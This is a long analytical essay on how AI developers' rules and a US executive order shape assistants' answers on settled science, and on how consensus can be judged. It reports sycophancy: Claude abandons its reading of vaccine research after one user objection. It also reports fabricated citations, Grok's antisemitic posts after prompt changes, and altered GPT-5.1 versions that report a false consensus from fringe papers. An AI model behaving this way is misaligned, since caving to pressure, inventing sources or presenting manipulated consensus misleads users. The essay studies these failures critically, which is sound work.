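For questions about policy, a list of faults can reasonably substitute for a definition of bias, as it does when a driving examiner marks a test. This works less well for settled science, because "bias" could mean at least two things. The answer "yes, humans are causing the warming" is unbiased if bias means distance from the evidence, but it leans left if bias means distance from the midpoint between the political parties, because more Democrats than Republicans accept it.

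OpenAI's list of five faults leaves open which of these meanings is intended, and none of the faults involves checking an answer against the evidence. A model could calmly tell a sceptic that the cause of the warming is disputed, offer no opinion of its own, and describe both camps at equal length, and a grader could find nothing wrong. Whether a plain statement of the cause also passes depends on whether the grader regards the topic as contested. The reported 30% drop therefore suggests that the models improved in tone and became less one-sided, but it isn't evidence that they became more accurate on politically charged facts.

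### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the version of Grok that replies to posts on X started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The published prompt told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

Around July 6, 2025, xAI added two instructions to Grok's prompt: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI deleted the line on politically incorrect claims. The company later put most of the blame on other, outdated instructions that had come back into use by accident, so it's unclear how much this line contributed.

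Both July instructions include a safeguard. "Well substantiated" excludes claims without evidence, and "subjective viewpoints" excludes measurements. But instructions also affect which claims a model looks for. Anthropic's calibration rule applies to every claim, whether or not it offends anyone. xAI specifically encouraged politically incorrect claims, and a model that reads that instruction before every conversation may start to count unpopularity in a claim's favour. The instruction about authority could do more damage to science, because expert consensus is a kind of mainstream authority. "Don't defer blindly" is good advice for a researcher who can repeat the measurements, but an assistant can't, and has to rely partly on who agrees with whom. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok 4.3 gave sceptics weaker climate answers than most of its rivals did, although nothing in the experiment links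 this to the prompt.

Google and Meta have published less on this. Google's public description of the Gemini app says it should offer a range of views when a user asks for an opinion on a contested matter without giving their own. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, while Anthropic measured 9% using different prompts. Basing a rule on whether an issue is "contentious" is risky, because an issue becomes contentious as soon as enough people argue about it, as they have about the climate for decades. Anthropic's condition depends instead on whether consensus exists.

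### The US executive order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It limits federal agencies to buying language models whose developers follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
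- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order covers only federal purchases, so it doesn't restrict what developers sell to other customers. But developers that want government contracts may prefer to train one model for all their customers, and then the public would also use a model that meets the order's conditions.

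The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued the implementing guidance on December 11, 2025. Agencies had to write the two principles into their contracts for language models, and had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure. Vendors supply documents such as acceptable use policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies don't have to test models for truthfulness, and the guidance doesn't set a minimum score. The order lets an agency charge a vendor for the cost of removing its system if the vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem.

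The truth-seeking principle is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI ask for, and a scientist could hardly object to its wording. The problem is that the agency buying a model also judges whether the model is truthful, and the agency answers to a president with views on some of the questions. The administration's AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. A cautious vendor would notice that the plan lists climate change alongside diversity, equity and inclusion, which the order treats as the leading example of dogma, even though this isn't an instruction about what models should answer.

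### The same question under each set of rules

If someone asks whether humans are causing global warming, all these rules lead to "yes". Anthropic considers vagueness dishonest when the evidence is strong, as it is here. OpenAI treats the question as one with a well-supported scientific answer. xAI's instructions allow any well-substantiated claim, and the executive order requires truthful answers to factual questions. The order's clause on uncertainty covers questions on which reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It applies to how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will produce, because the plausible range is still wide, but not to the main cause of warming.

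Differences appear when the user replies, "No, it's natural." Under OpenAI's 2024 example, the model would have dropped the subject. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, but also to tell them things they may not want to hear, so Claude should explain the evidence and leave the user free to reject it. Under Grok's 2025 instructions, the response would depend heavily on what the user says next. If the user argues that the consensus is a product of biased media, the instructions already contain part of that claim.

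The developers' rules and the executive order agree more than one might expect about requests for an essay arguing that the warming is natural. Anthropic treats persuasive writing on request as performance rather than lying, so Claude can write the essay and may add a note that it doesn't reflect the evidence. OpenAI's rule on opinion spectrums probably permits the essay too, and the executive order makes an exception for judgements that the user prompts. These rules protect the person who asked, who knows what they asked for, but do little for people who later read the essay without the note.

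The rules differ most for companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose an oil company runs a customer assistant and secretly instructs it to tell people that global warming is natural. Anthropic lets such companies restrict Claude to certain topics, so the assistant could decline to discuss the climate, but they can't have it give false information that could deceive users. OpenAI's rules look more permissive. In the February 2025 version, the rules on lying and objectivity were set at the user level, which developers' instructions outrank. OpenAI's separate usage policies might still forbid the deception. Under the executive order, a federal agency shouldn't buy the oil company's assistant, because its answers would be untruthful and users couldn't see the slant.

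Finally, suppose a federal agency asks a model it has bought this question while the agency's leadership disputes the answer. The truth-seeking principle still requires a "yes". But the vendor knows that the agency can cancel the contract, and the easiest way to avoid a complaint is to soften the answer with a sentence about ongoing debate. Anthropic's rules against deliberate vagueness and misleading emphasis don't mention such a sentence, but they would probably rule it out for any customer. The executive order would prevent it only if the agency were willing to enforce the order against an answer it likes.

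## How an assistant can tell whether experts agree

Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to state settled findings plainly, but neither explains how a model should recognise them. An assistant can't survey experts itself, so it has to rely on other people's measurements of agreement, some of which are much better than others.

### Counting papers

The best-known counts of scientific agreement are about climate change. In an early one, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 journal abstracts published from 1993 to 2003 and listed in a database under "global climate change". About three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was causing the warming. None rejected the finding, and the rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

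Cook and colleagues (2013) did the same with 11,944 abstracts in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. The famous 97% figure comes from this study and leaves out the two thirds of abstracts that took no position. Critics have treated those abstracts as undecided, probably wrongly, since someone writing about coral has no more reason to restate the cause of global warming than a geologist has to restate that the continents move. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own full papers, the share with no position fell to about 36%, and agreement among the rest was still 97%.

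Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) drew 3,000 papers at random from the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 for *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature*, and found four that were sceptical. Their figure of over 99% compares sceptical papers with all the others, including those that took no position, so part of the apparent rise from the earlier figure of 97% comes from a different way of counting.

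The result of a count also depends on the exact claim being counted. Fewer than a hundred of the abstracts Cook reviewed explicitly attributed more than half of the warming to humans. Most of those he counted as agreeing endorsed a less specific claim, so an assistant shouldn't use his 97% to support a precise estimate of the human share. A count also gives every paper equal weight, whether it reports a large trial or a weak one, and whether its authors wrote one paper on the subject or forty.

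### Polling experts and assessing the evidence

A survey counts people instead of papers, but someone has to decide who is an expert. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) got answers from 3,146 earth scientists, about three in ten of those they invited. Of these, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among specialists who published mostly on climate, 97% agreed, but that group was small (75 of 77 people).

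Limiting a survey to specialists usually makes it more informative, because they know the evidence. But it can also mislead, because people may choose a field whose claims they already believe. Nearly all homeopaths believe that homeopathy works, and a survey of "researchers active in homeopathy" would also find a consensus. An assistant should therefore also check whether the finding is accepted by scientists in neighbouring fields, who can judge the methods and have no stake in the result.

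Formal assessments are direct reviews of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, recruits researchers to review the literature every six or seven years. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and called human influence on global warming "unequivocal". IPCC authors rate the amount and quality of evidence separately from the degree of agreement, which helps with questions on which researchers agree but have little evidence. But governments approve the summary line by line, so it is an official position as well as a scientific one.

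Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, assesses evidence rather than counting opinions. Its reviewers search for every study on a narrow question, judge how likely each one's results are to be biased, combine the results where they can, and rate how certain the conclusion is. One large, careful trial can outweigh twenty poor ones. Its 2021 updated review of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine covered 138 studies and about 23 million children, and found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism.

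Assessments are slow, and people misread them. After a 2023 Cochrane review of masks and other physical measures, commentators said that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then explained that the results were inconclusive. An assistant that repeated the commentators' claim would have mistaken a lack of clear evidence for evidence that masks have no effect.

A recent formal assessment is usually the best place to start, because somebody has already weighed the studies against each other. Surveys help where no assessment exists or the last one is old. Paper counts are more useful for checking whether dissent is common in a literature than for deciding who is right.

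### When agreement is evidence

All of these methods can show that experts agree. Philosophers have worked in some detail on the separate question of whether that agreement is a good reason to believe them.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. To show why, Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose expert X believes hypothesis H. How much this should move a layperson depends on the ratio

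P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the layperson multiplies this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose expert X would believe hypothesis H 90% of the time if H were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 4.5, so learning that X believes H raises someone's belief in H from 50% to 82%. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, Y's ratio is also 4.5, and belief rises to 95%. If Y blindly follows X, Y would agree with X whether or not H is true, so Y's ratio is 1 and belief stays at 82%. It also stays at 82% if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

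Y's agreement can be evidence even if she doesn't work alone. She might listen to X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed, and agree only if she finds none. If she would agree 95% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, belief rises to 88%. This is roughly what happens when scientists read each other's papers critically, and Goldman thinks a layperson can often presume some independence among them. But he warns against automatically siding with the larger camp when experts are split, because a small group whose members check things for themselves can outweigh a large one whose members follow a leader.

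Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the argument about followers, replying that the principle behind it isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. If sensible followers had a choice of teachers and all picked the same one, their choice is some evidence about that teacher, even if they never check what he says afterwards.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that dividing up the work and arguing over the results makes scientists' opinions depend on one another, yet seems to make the group more reliable. He proposes asking what best explains a consensus. The experts may know the answer, but they may also have got lucky, all been misled by something, or agreed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. He argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each a matter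 of degree.

- *Social calibration:* the experts mean the same thing by their key terms and share standards of evidence. Miller cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, whose delegates agreed on a text partly because phrases like "reproductive rights" could mean different things to different delegations.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence:* several kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
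- *Social diversity:* the people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that the diversity condition is needed even when the evidence is varied. In it, laboratory and population studies all suggest that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every one of them. The companies' money then explains the agreement better than the harmlessness of smoke would.

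The consensus on the cause of global warming does well by all these measures. Thermometers, ocean measurements, satellite readings and the chemical signature of the extra carbon dioxide all support it. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed, which a brighter sun would not explain. Researchers in rival countries agree, as did scientists at the oil company Exxon, who projected the warming in internal work in the 1970s and 1980s.

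Oreskes draws a similar conclusion from history. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that there is no single scientific method, and that scientific claims earn trust through the social process by which scientists vet them. She told the Harvard Gazette, in *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, that she had settled on five elements: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. One of her cautionary examples is the nineteenth-century theory that higher education damaged women's fertility, which was based on only seven women. Someone judging that theory at the time would have learned more from the number of women examined than from the number of doctors who agreed.

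### How many opinions a thousand experts are worth

A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much shared error matters. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The experts count in full if ρ is 0 and as one person, like the guru and his followers, if ρ is 1. For 1,000 experts with ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10 independent experts. With ρ = 0.01, it gives 1,000 / 10.99, or about 91.

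Adding experts soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a million experts still count as fewer than ten. This is also why 10,000 doctors with slightly correlated errors were so much riskier than 10,000 independent ones. Reducing the correlation helps much more. Fifty experts with ρ = 0.01 count as about 34, more than three times as many as the thousand with ρ = 0.1, so Goldman's small independent group can count for more than a large group whose errors are correlated.

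The correlation here is between experts' errors. Their opinions can be highly correlated because they have all seen the truth, which isn't a problem. But an outsider sees only the opinions, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for climatology or virology, so an assistant can't use the formula to work out how strong the evidence from a given consensus is. The formula does show that a headcount is the wrong measure, and that ten independent opinions are still strong evidence. If ten people who are each right 80% of the time independently reach the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the chance that they're all wrong is about one in a million.

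### Stomach ulcers

A bacterium is the main cause of most stomach ulcers, but for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that the cause was excess acid. Miller lists several reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist named Palmer had published a study in 1954 that seemed to rule out bacteria, and the people who doubted it had far less standing. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. And drug companies had little interest in a cure, because they earned more from patients who took patented acid-reducing drugs for life than from patients who took antibiotics once.

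These influences had little to do with one another, which is a problem for the view that different biases cancel out. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had argued that a large group with no bias in common is unlikely to agree on a falsehood. Miller replies that unrelated biases can happen to favor the same view, and that near-agreement is more likely than it seems. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to hold a view, for whatever reason, the chance that all of them hold it is under 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. A poll that finds 95% agreement therefore shows that something led nearly everyone to the same view, but it doesn't identify the cause.

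Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, and Robin Warren first reported the bacteria in 1983. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of them and fell ill. Trials showing that antibiotics kept ulcers from returning came some years later, and a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Given when the trials came, it is a little unfair to say, as people often do, that experts refused to look at proof.

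In 1988, most doctors thought acid caused ulcers, but journals had already published evidence that a bacterium caused many of them and that antibiotics could cure them. The consensus therefore no longer met Miller's condition on evidence. An assistant that checked only how many doctors agreed would have missed this and told a patient that acid causes ulcers. An answer that gave both the majority view and the new evidence would have been accurate and far more useful.

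### Where Covid-19 came from

In February 2020 *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists condemning "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. In March 2020, Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Messages made public in 2023 show that some of them had taken the possibility of a laboratory accident very seriously a few weeks earlier. They say new evidence changed their minds, which is possible, but the published wording was much firmer than the evidence allowed.

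Many journalists then described the laboratory hypothesis as debunked, and for a few months in 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. A language model trained on text from 2020 would have reflected an expert consensus that nobody had properly measured.

Miller gives an older example of the same thing. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreement among them about safe doses. The geneticists worried that if they looked divided, physicists would take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

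The evidence on the origin of Covid-19 now favours an animal source but is not conclusive. The earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and researchers have found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible animals, such as raccoon dogs, in the same stalls. But nobody has found an infected animal from there, and critics argue that the early search for cases focused too heavily on the market. Nobody has shown that the Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the outbreak, but China has not released the records that might rule this out. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals but could not exclude a laboratory accident. Intelligence agencies disagree with one another, mostly with low confidence. In a survey published in 2024, 168 virologists and other specialists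 gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%, and a research accident 21%.

The scientists of 2020 may well have been right about where the virus came from, but they were wrong to present a likely answer as a settled one. An assistant should say that most specialists think an animal origin is more likely, and that a laboratory accident remains possible.

### Report the consensus, or judge the evidence?

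In cases like these, people may want an assistant to read the studies and draw its own conclusions. Whether it should do so depends on how often it is right compared with the experts.

For an assistant, always deferring to the consensus and always judging for itself are both poor rules. The following figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate why. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question the consensus is right 98% of the time and the assistant's own reading is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two conflict, either the consensus is right and the assistant wrong (0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098) or the reverse (0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018), so the consensus is right in 84% of conflicts. But if the consensus was formed hastily or measured badly and is right only 80% of the time, the assistant is right in 69% of conflicts.

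The case for deferring is strongest on settled questions, because an assistant can't repeat the measurements and, as Collins and colleagues point out, hasn't spent years among specialists learning what to ignore. An assistant can also change its reading of the evidence when a user objects. *Artificial Ignorance*, an August 2026 article in Issues & Insights, describes an exchange between Claude and Just Facts, a US group that checks political claims. Claude had correctly noted that a difference in deaths between the vaccine and placebo groups in the Covid-19 trials was not statistically significant, but added that real-world evidence had "reversed" the result. That was a poor choice of word, because the trials hadn't established a difference to reverse. When Just Facts objected that real-world studies can mislead, Claude could have withdrawn the word and kept the point that later studies bear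 on whether vaccines save lives. Instead, it changed its reading of the whole body of research after that one message, thanked Just Facts and blamed its own deference to "institutional consensus".

Deferring to experts doesn't help with the many questions they have never formally assessed, or haven't reassessed since the best trial. Even to identify a consensus, an assistant has to judge which sources are current and who counts as an expert. Over time, if researchers consult assistants that only repeat the prevailing view, their errors may become more correlated, and their consensus will be weaker evidence. *Value of independence between experts* makes the related point that human groups are less likely to accept a false hypothesis when their members bring a wider range of critical viewpoints to it.

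When an assistant's view differs from the experts' view, it seems best to state them separately. For example, it could say, "Nearly all toxicologists think this additive is safe at normal doses. I find one recent study hard to square with that, and no review has covered it yet." The reader can then weigh each claim separately. If the assistant says only that "the additive is probably safe", the reader can't tell whether the "probably" came from toxicologists or from a language model. Keeping the claims separate also lets a specialist check the study and tell the developer if the assistant has misread it.

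When an assistant's own view matches the expert consensus, saying that it agrees adds little information. It learned its view largely from what the experts wrote, so it is close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, someone who would repeat the experts' view whether or not it was true. On settled questions, stating the assistant's view separately can also make readers think the matter is disputed. An answer about the cause of global warming needs only the consensus and the main lines of evidence.

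### How well models know the state of the science

All of this assumes that the assistant can report expert opinion correctly. There is some reason for optimism, because models mostly repeat the mainstream answers that dominate their training text. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) reports that even Grok gives accurate answers on climate, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops, and that this often annoys the person asking. But he stresses that a model's "consensus" is whatever answer the training and the prompt make most likely, not a vote of experts, so it can change with the wording of the question.

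An audit in *BMJ Open*, described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, found much worse results. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five subjects, and two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. The experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that they rated highly problematic. The chatbots almost always sounded confident and refused only two questions.

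The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a fair way to look for weaknesses, but the results don't show that half of all medical answers are wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem. The differences between topics and types of question are more informative than the total. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. A likely reason is that formal assessments cover vaccines thoroughly, while the evidence on diets is patchier and many people sell diets online. A chatbot asked to name several treatments has to keep going after it runs out of good ones, and open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 or so highly problematic answers.

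Chatbots do better on ordinary questions. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a test of older models on questions about weight-loss surgery, 5.36% of the chatbots' answers were incorrect, compared with 17.34% of the human experts' answers. Few audits include a human comparison, and without one a chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret. Bulian and colleagues found no major difference, even with models from 2023, between the quality of answers to questions drawn from climate myths and to popular search questions.

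Newer tests are harder to compare with the audit. In September 2025, for the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, a science writer put four questions to eight AI tools. None accepted a made-up use of an antipsychotic drug. But on homeopathy for colds and similar infections, ChatGPT left the user to choose between homeopaths and the scientific consensus, and Microsoft's Copilot more or less endorsed it. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reports more dangerous failures in a test of four chatbots, including advice that infants should drink water. These are small tests or secondhand reports, and the models have changed since. Together with Timoneda's climate results, they suggest that current assistants usually know a well-documented consensus and are less reliable where the literature is thin or much of it comes from enthusiasts.

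AI assistants can also be made to report a consensus that doesn't exist. In an experiment with fringe physics papers by Collins and colleagues, altered versions of GPT-5.1 scored between 0 and 2 on each of eleven questions from two fields, while the ordinary model scored between 6 and 10. The team members who weren't physicists said they couldn't have told the difference without help.

When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant, the altered model replied that "across the literature" researchers consistently think so. That literature was the ten papers, which derive the constant from packed spheres, knots in spacetime, the golden ratio and the mathematics of chaos, among other things. The model presented these as many routes to one conclusion, but the theories share little beyond the belief that some explanation exists, which in Miller's terms is close to the opposite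 of consilience. An assistant that searches the web could make the same mistake without any hostile instruction if its search returned ten pages from one small part of a subject.

### Automatic consensus meters

Some research tools now measure agreement automatically. One of them, Consensus, searches the scientific literature, summarises the results and, for some questions, shows a bar called the Consensus Meter with the share of papers it classes as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The meter counts papers, as Cook did, but it includes at most ten in the free mode, often judged only by their abstracts.

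The McGill Office for Science and Society tried the meter on "Can ivermectin treat cancer?". The text correctly said that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but most of the meter's bar was in favour. The meter doesn't seem to account for the quality of each study. A person who asks this question wants to know about people, so a promising result in mice shouldn't count as a "yes".

A small sample of papers can also misrepresent the field by chance. Suppose 80% of papers on a question answer "yes", and the tool picks ten at random. About one time in eight, six or fewer will say "yes", and the bar will make the field look much more divided than it is. In practice, the tool's choice of papers depends on the wording of the question, which may be worse. When asked about the "benefits" of cupping, an alternative therapy that applies suction to the skin, the tool gave a sympathetic answer. When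 asked for the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and found too little good evidence. Three identical questions about taking acetaminophen in pregnancy got three different summaries, and only one mentioned that the illness, rather than the drug, might explain the risk.

Counting papers is least reliable for therapies that most scientists think implausible. People who believe in ear acupuncture run trials of it, while most sceptics don't bother, and those who do criticise it often write on blogs and in magazines that literature searches don't cover. A meter based on paper counts therefore mostly measures who cared enough to publish. A tool could reduce the problem by counting only studies in humans, weighting them by size and quality, and showing a recent formal assessment above the meter's bar whenever there is one.

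### The charge of political bias

Some critics think that models often present the opinion of the political left as consensus. They can point to many studies that found models give left-leaning answers to political questions. But Issues & Insights concedes that this lean doesn't make a model's factual claims false.

Just Facts tried to test the facts directly by writing 100 multiple-choice questions, some aimed at falsehoods popular on the left and others at falsehoods popular on the right. It published its plan and its answers.

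| Model | Correct on questions aimed at falsehoods from the right | Correct on questions aimed at falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. Just Facts also chose the questions and decided the correct answers, so the gaps could reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets, which is hard to check. Most of its published examples, such as whether government funding per college student has risen, concern official statistics rather than scientific consensus. The test still deserves to be taken seriously, because its questions have definite answers and an assistant that is more likely to make the errors one party favours is inaccurate as well as unbalanced.

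Whether the same bias distorts models' reports of scientific consensus is a separate question. A reasonable way to check is to ask them about topics where the evidence is uncomfortable for parts of the left, such as the safety of approved genetically modified foods. If models merely repeated left-wing opinion, their answers would be less firm on those topics than on climate. Hausfather's impression is that they are accurate on both, though that is one scientist's impression and not a test. The charge of bias is more plausible outside science. For example, "Experts agree that we need a carbon tax" presents a policy as a finding, and it would be fair to call that bias even if every economist in the country agreed.

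The critics also have a point about how assistants use the word "consensus". In the exchange about the vaccine trials, Claude appealed to "the broader scientific consensus" without saying who had established it or how. A sceptic can't check that claim and has little reason to accept it. An assistant can do better by naming its source, such as the IPCC's 2021 assessment or a particular Cochrane review, as long as the source is real. In Just Facts' test, only 46% of the 419 sources the models gave both existed and supported the answer. Just Facts submitted its questions in bulk as a spreadsheet, which may have made the models do worse than they would on a single question. But 104 of the links led to pages that didn't exist, and a reader who followed one would reasonably doubt even a correct answer.

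## When official bodies contradict the research or one another

AI assistants often cite government agencies for health claims. That's usually a good choice, because agencies employ specialists to read studies that few other people have time for. But relying on agencies also means that whoever rewrites an agency's web page can change what assistants tell people.

### Why a changed page can change the answer

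*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 freely downloadable language models choose between sources that contradict each other. The researchers gave the models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers first left the tables unlabelled, then attributed each to an invented source and measured how much the labels shifted the answer. Across 7,440 pairs, nearly all the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users.

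Models could reverse this ranking and prefer a less credible source's claim if it appeared more than once. This is a version of Goldman's problem of the guru and his followers.

Trusting the government was sensible in this experiment because the invented agency was usually the right one to ask, such as a civil registry for facts about a person. The people were invented too, so the models' training data had no information about them. For vaccines, the training data includes decades of research, so an agency's name should count for less, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

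Commercial assistants differ in how often they rely on official pages. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 100 common health questions and requested links. Government pages made up 19.3% of the 615 sources it cited, compared with 5.7% for peer-reviewed journals. According to BrightEdge's *Institution or Platform*, which uses the company's own tracking data, ChatGPT cites the US National Institutes of Health in 43% of health prompts and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 18%.

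By contrast, government health institutions and academic journals together made up under 1% of citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*. The queries were in German, though, and eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* cautions against applying the result to other countries. A rewritten CDC page probably affects an American using ChatGPT much more than a German reading an AI Overview.

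### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 19, 2025, the CDC said on its autism and vaccines page that studies had found no link between the two. Goodman (2025), in *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines*, reported that the CDC now rejected this conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had "not ruled out" a link between infant vaccines and autism.

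The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk. KFF Health News traced this to a promise that Senator Bill Cassidy said he had secured before he voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. An assistant that retrieved only the heading would have reported the opposite of one that retrieved the text underneath.

CDC officials said that political appointees in the health department made the change without consulting the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. If so, the agency's official position changed without input from its specialists.

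In *CDC Quietly Rewrites Its Vaccine–Autism Guidance*, Demasi sets out and welcomes the new text's argument. The CDC separated the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine from the vaccines that babies get in their first year. For MMR, it still cited strong evidence of no association, though it criticized the studies' methods. For the infant vaccines, it cited reviews from 1991, 2012 and 2021 that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link.

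The evidence that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism is very strong. In one of the largest studies, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. Doctors diagnosed 6,517 of them with autism. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the autism rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The study also found no increase among vaccinated children who had an autistic sibling and so might be more vulnerable.

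No study can rule out an effect of every size, so "not ruled out" applies to any suspected cause. It is more useful to ask how large an effect is consistent with the data. The top of the Danish interval is a 2% rise in the rate of diagnosis. About 1% of the children received a diagnosis during the study, so a 2% rise would mean roughly two extra diagnoses per 10,000 vaccinated children. The central estimate is a slight decrease.

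This calculation accounts for chance but not for every difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated families. A randomised trial would deal with those differences, but running one would leave thousands of children unprotected against measles, so researchers repeat the comparison in other populations instead. ma.hu's *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak* (2026) describes the latest comparison, in which Burstain and colleagues analysed the records of 2,560,035 American children up to the age of eight and found no raised risk of autism after MMR.

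The CDC's point about infant vaccines is stronger, because researchers have studied most of them less thoroughly individually. But "inadequate to accept or reject" means a review found too few suitable studies, not that the studies it found suggested harm. Researchers have also tested features that these vaccines share. In 2013 a CDC team compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no difference in how many antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, they had received from vaccines in their first two years. In 2025 a Danish team studied 1.2 million children and found no higher rate of autism among those whose vaccines had contained more aluminium. Burstain and colleagues studied a booster against pneumococcal disease and also found no raised risk.

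So the accurate answer distinguishes between vaccines slightly more than the CDC's old wording did. Researchers have tested MMR about as well as they can test anything of this kind, and the more limited evidence on infant vaccines supports the same conclusion. In its new text, the CDC rejected a statement about all vaccines because of a gap in the research on some of them.

### The replies, and the page today

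Medical and autism organisations objected at once. Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he didn't know whether people could still trust what came from the CDC. AUCD's joint *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the new claim false and cited dozens of high-quality studies. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) noted that the World Health Organization (WHO) restated in December that vaccines don't cause autism. The health department's spokesman replied that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and the update reflected "gold standard" science.

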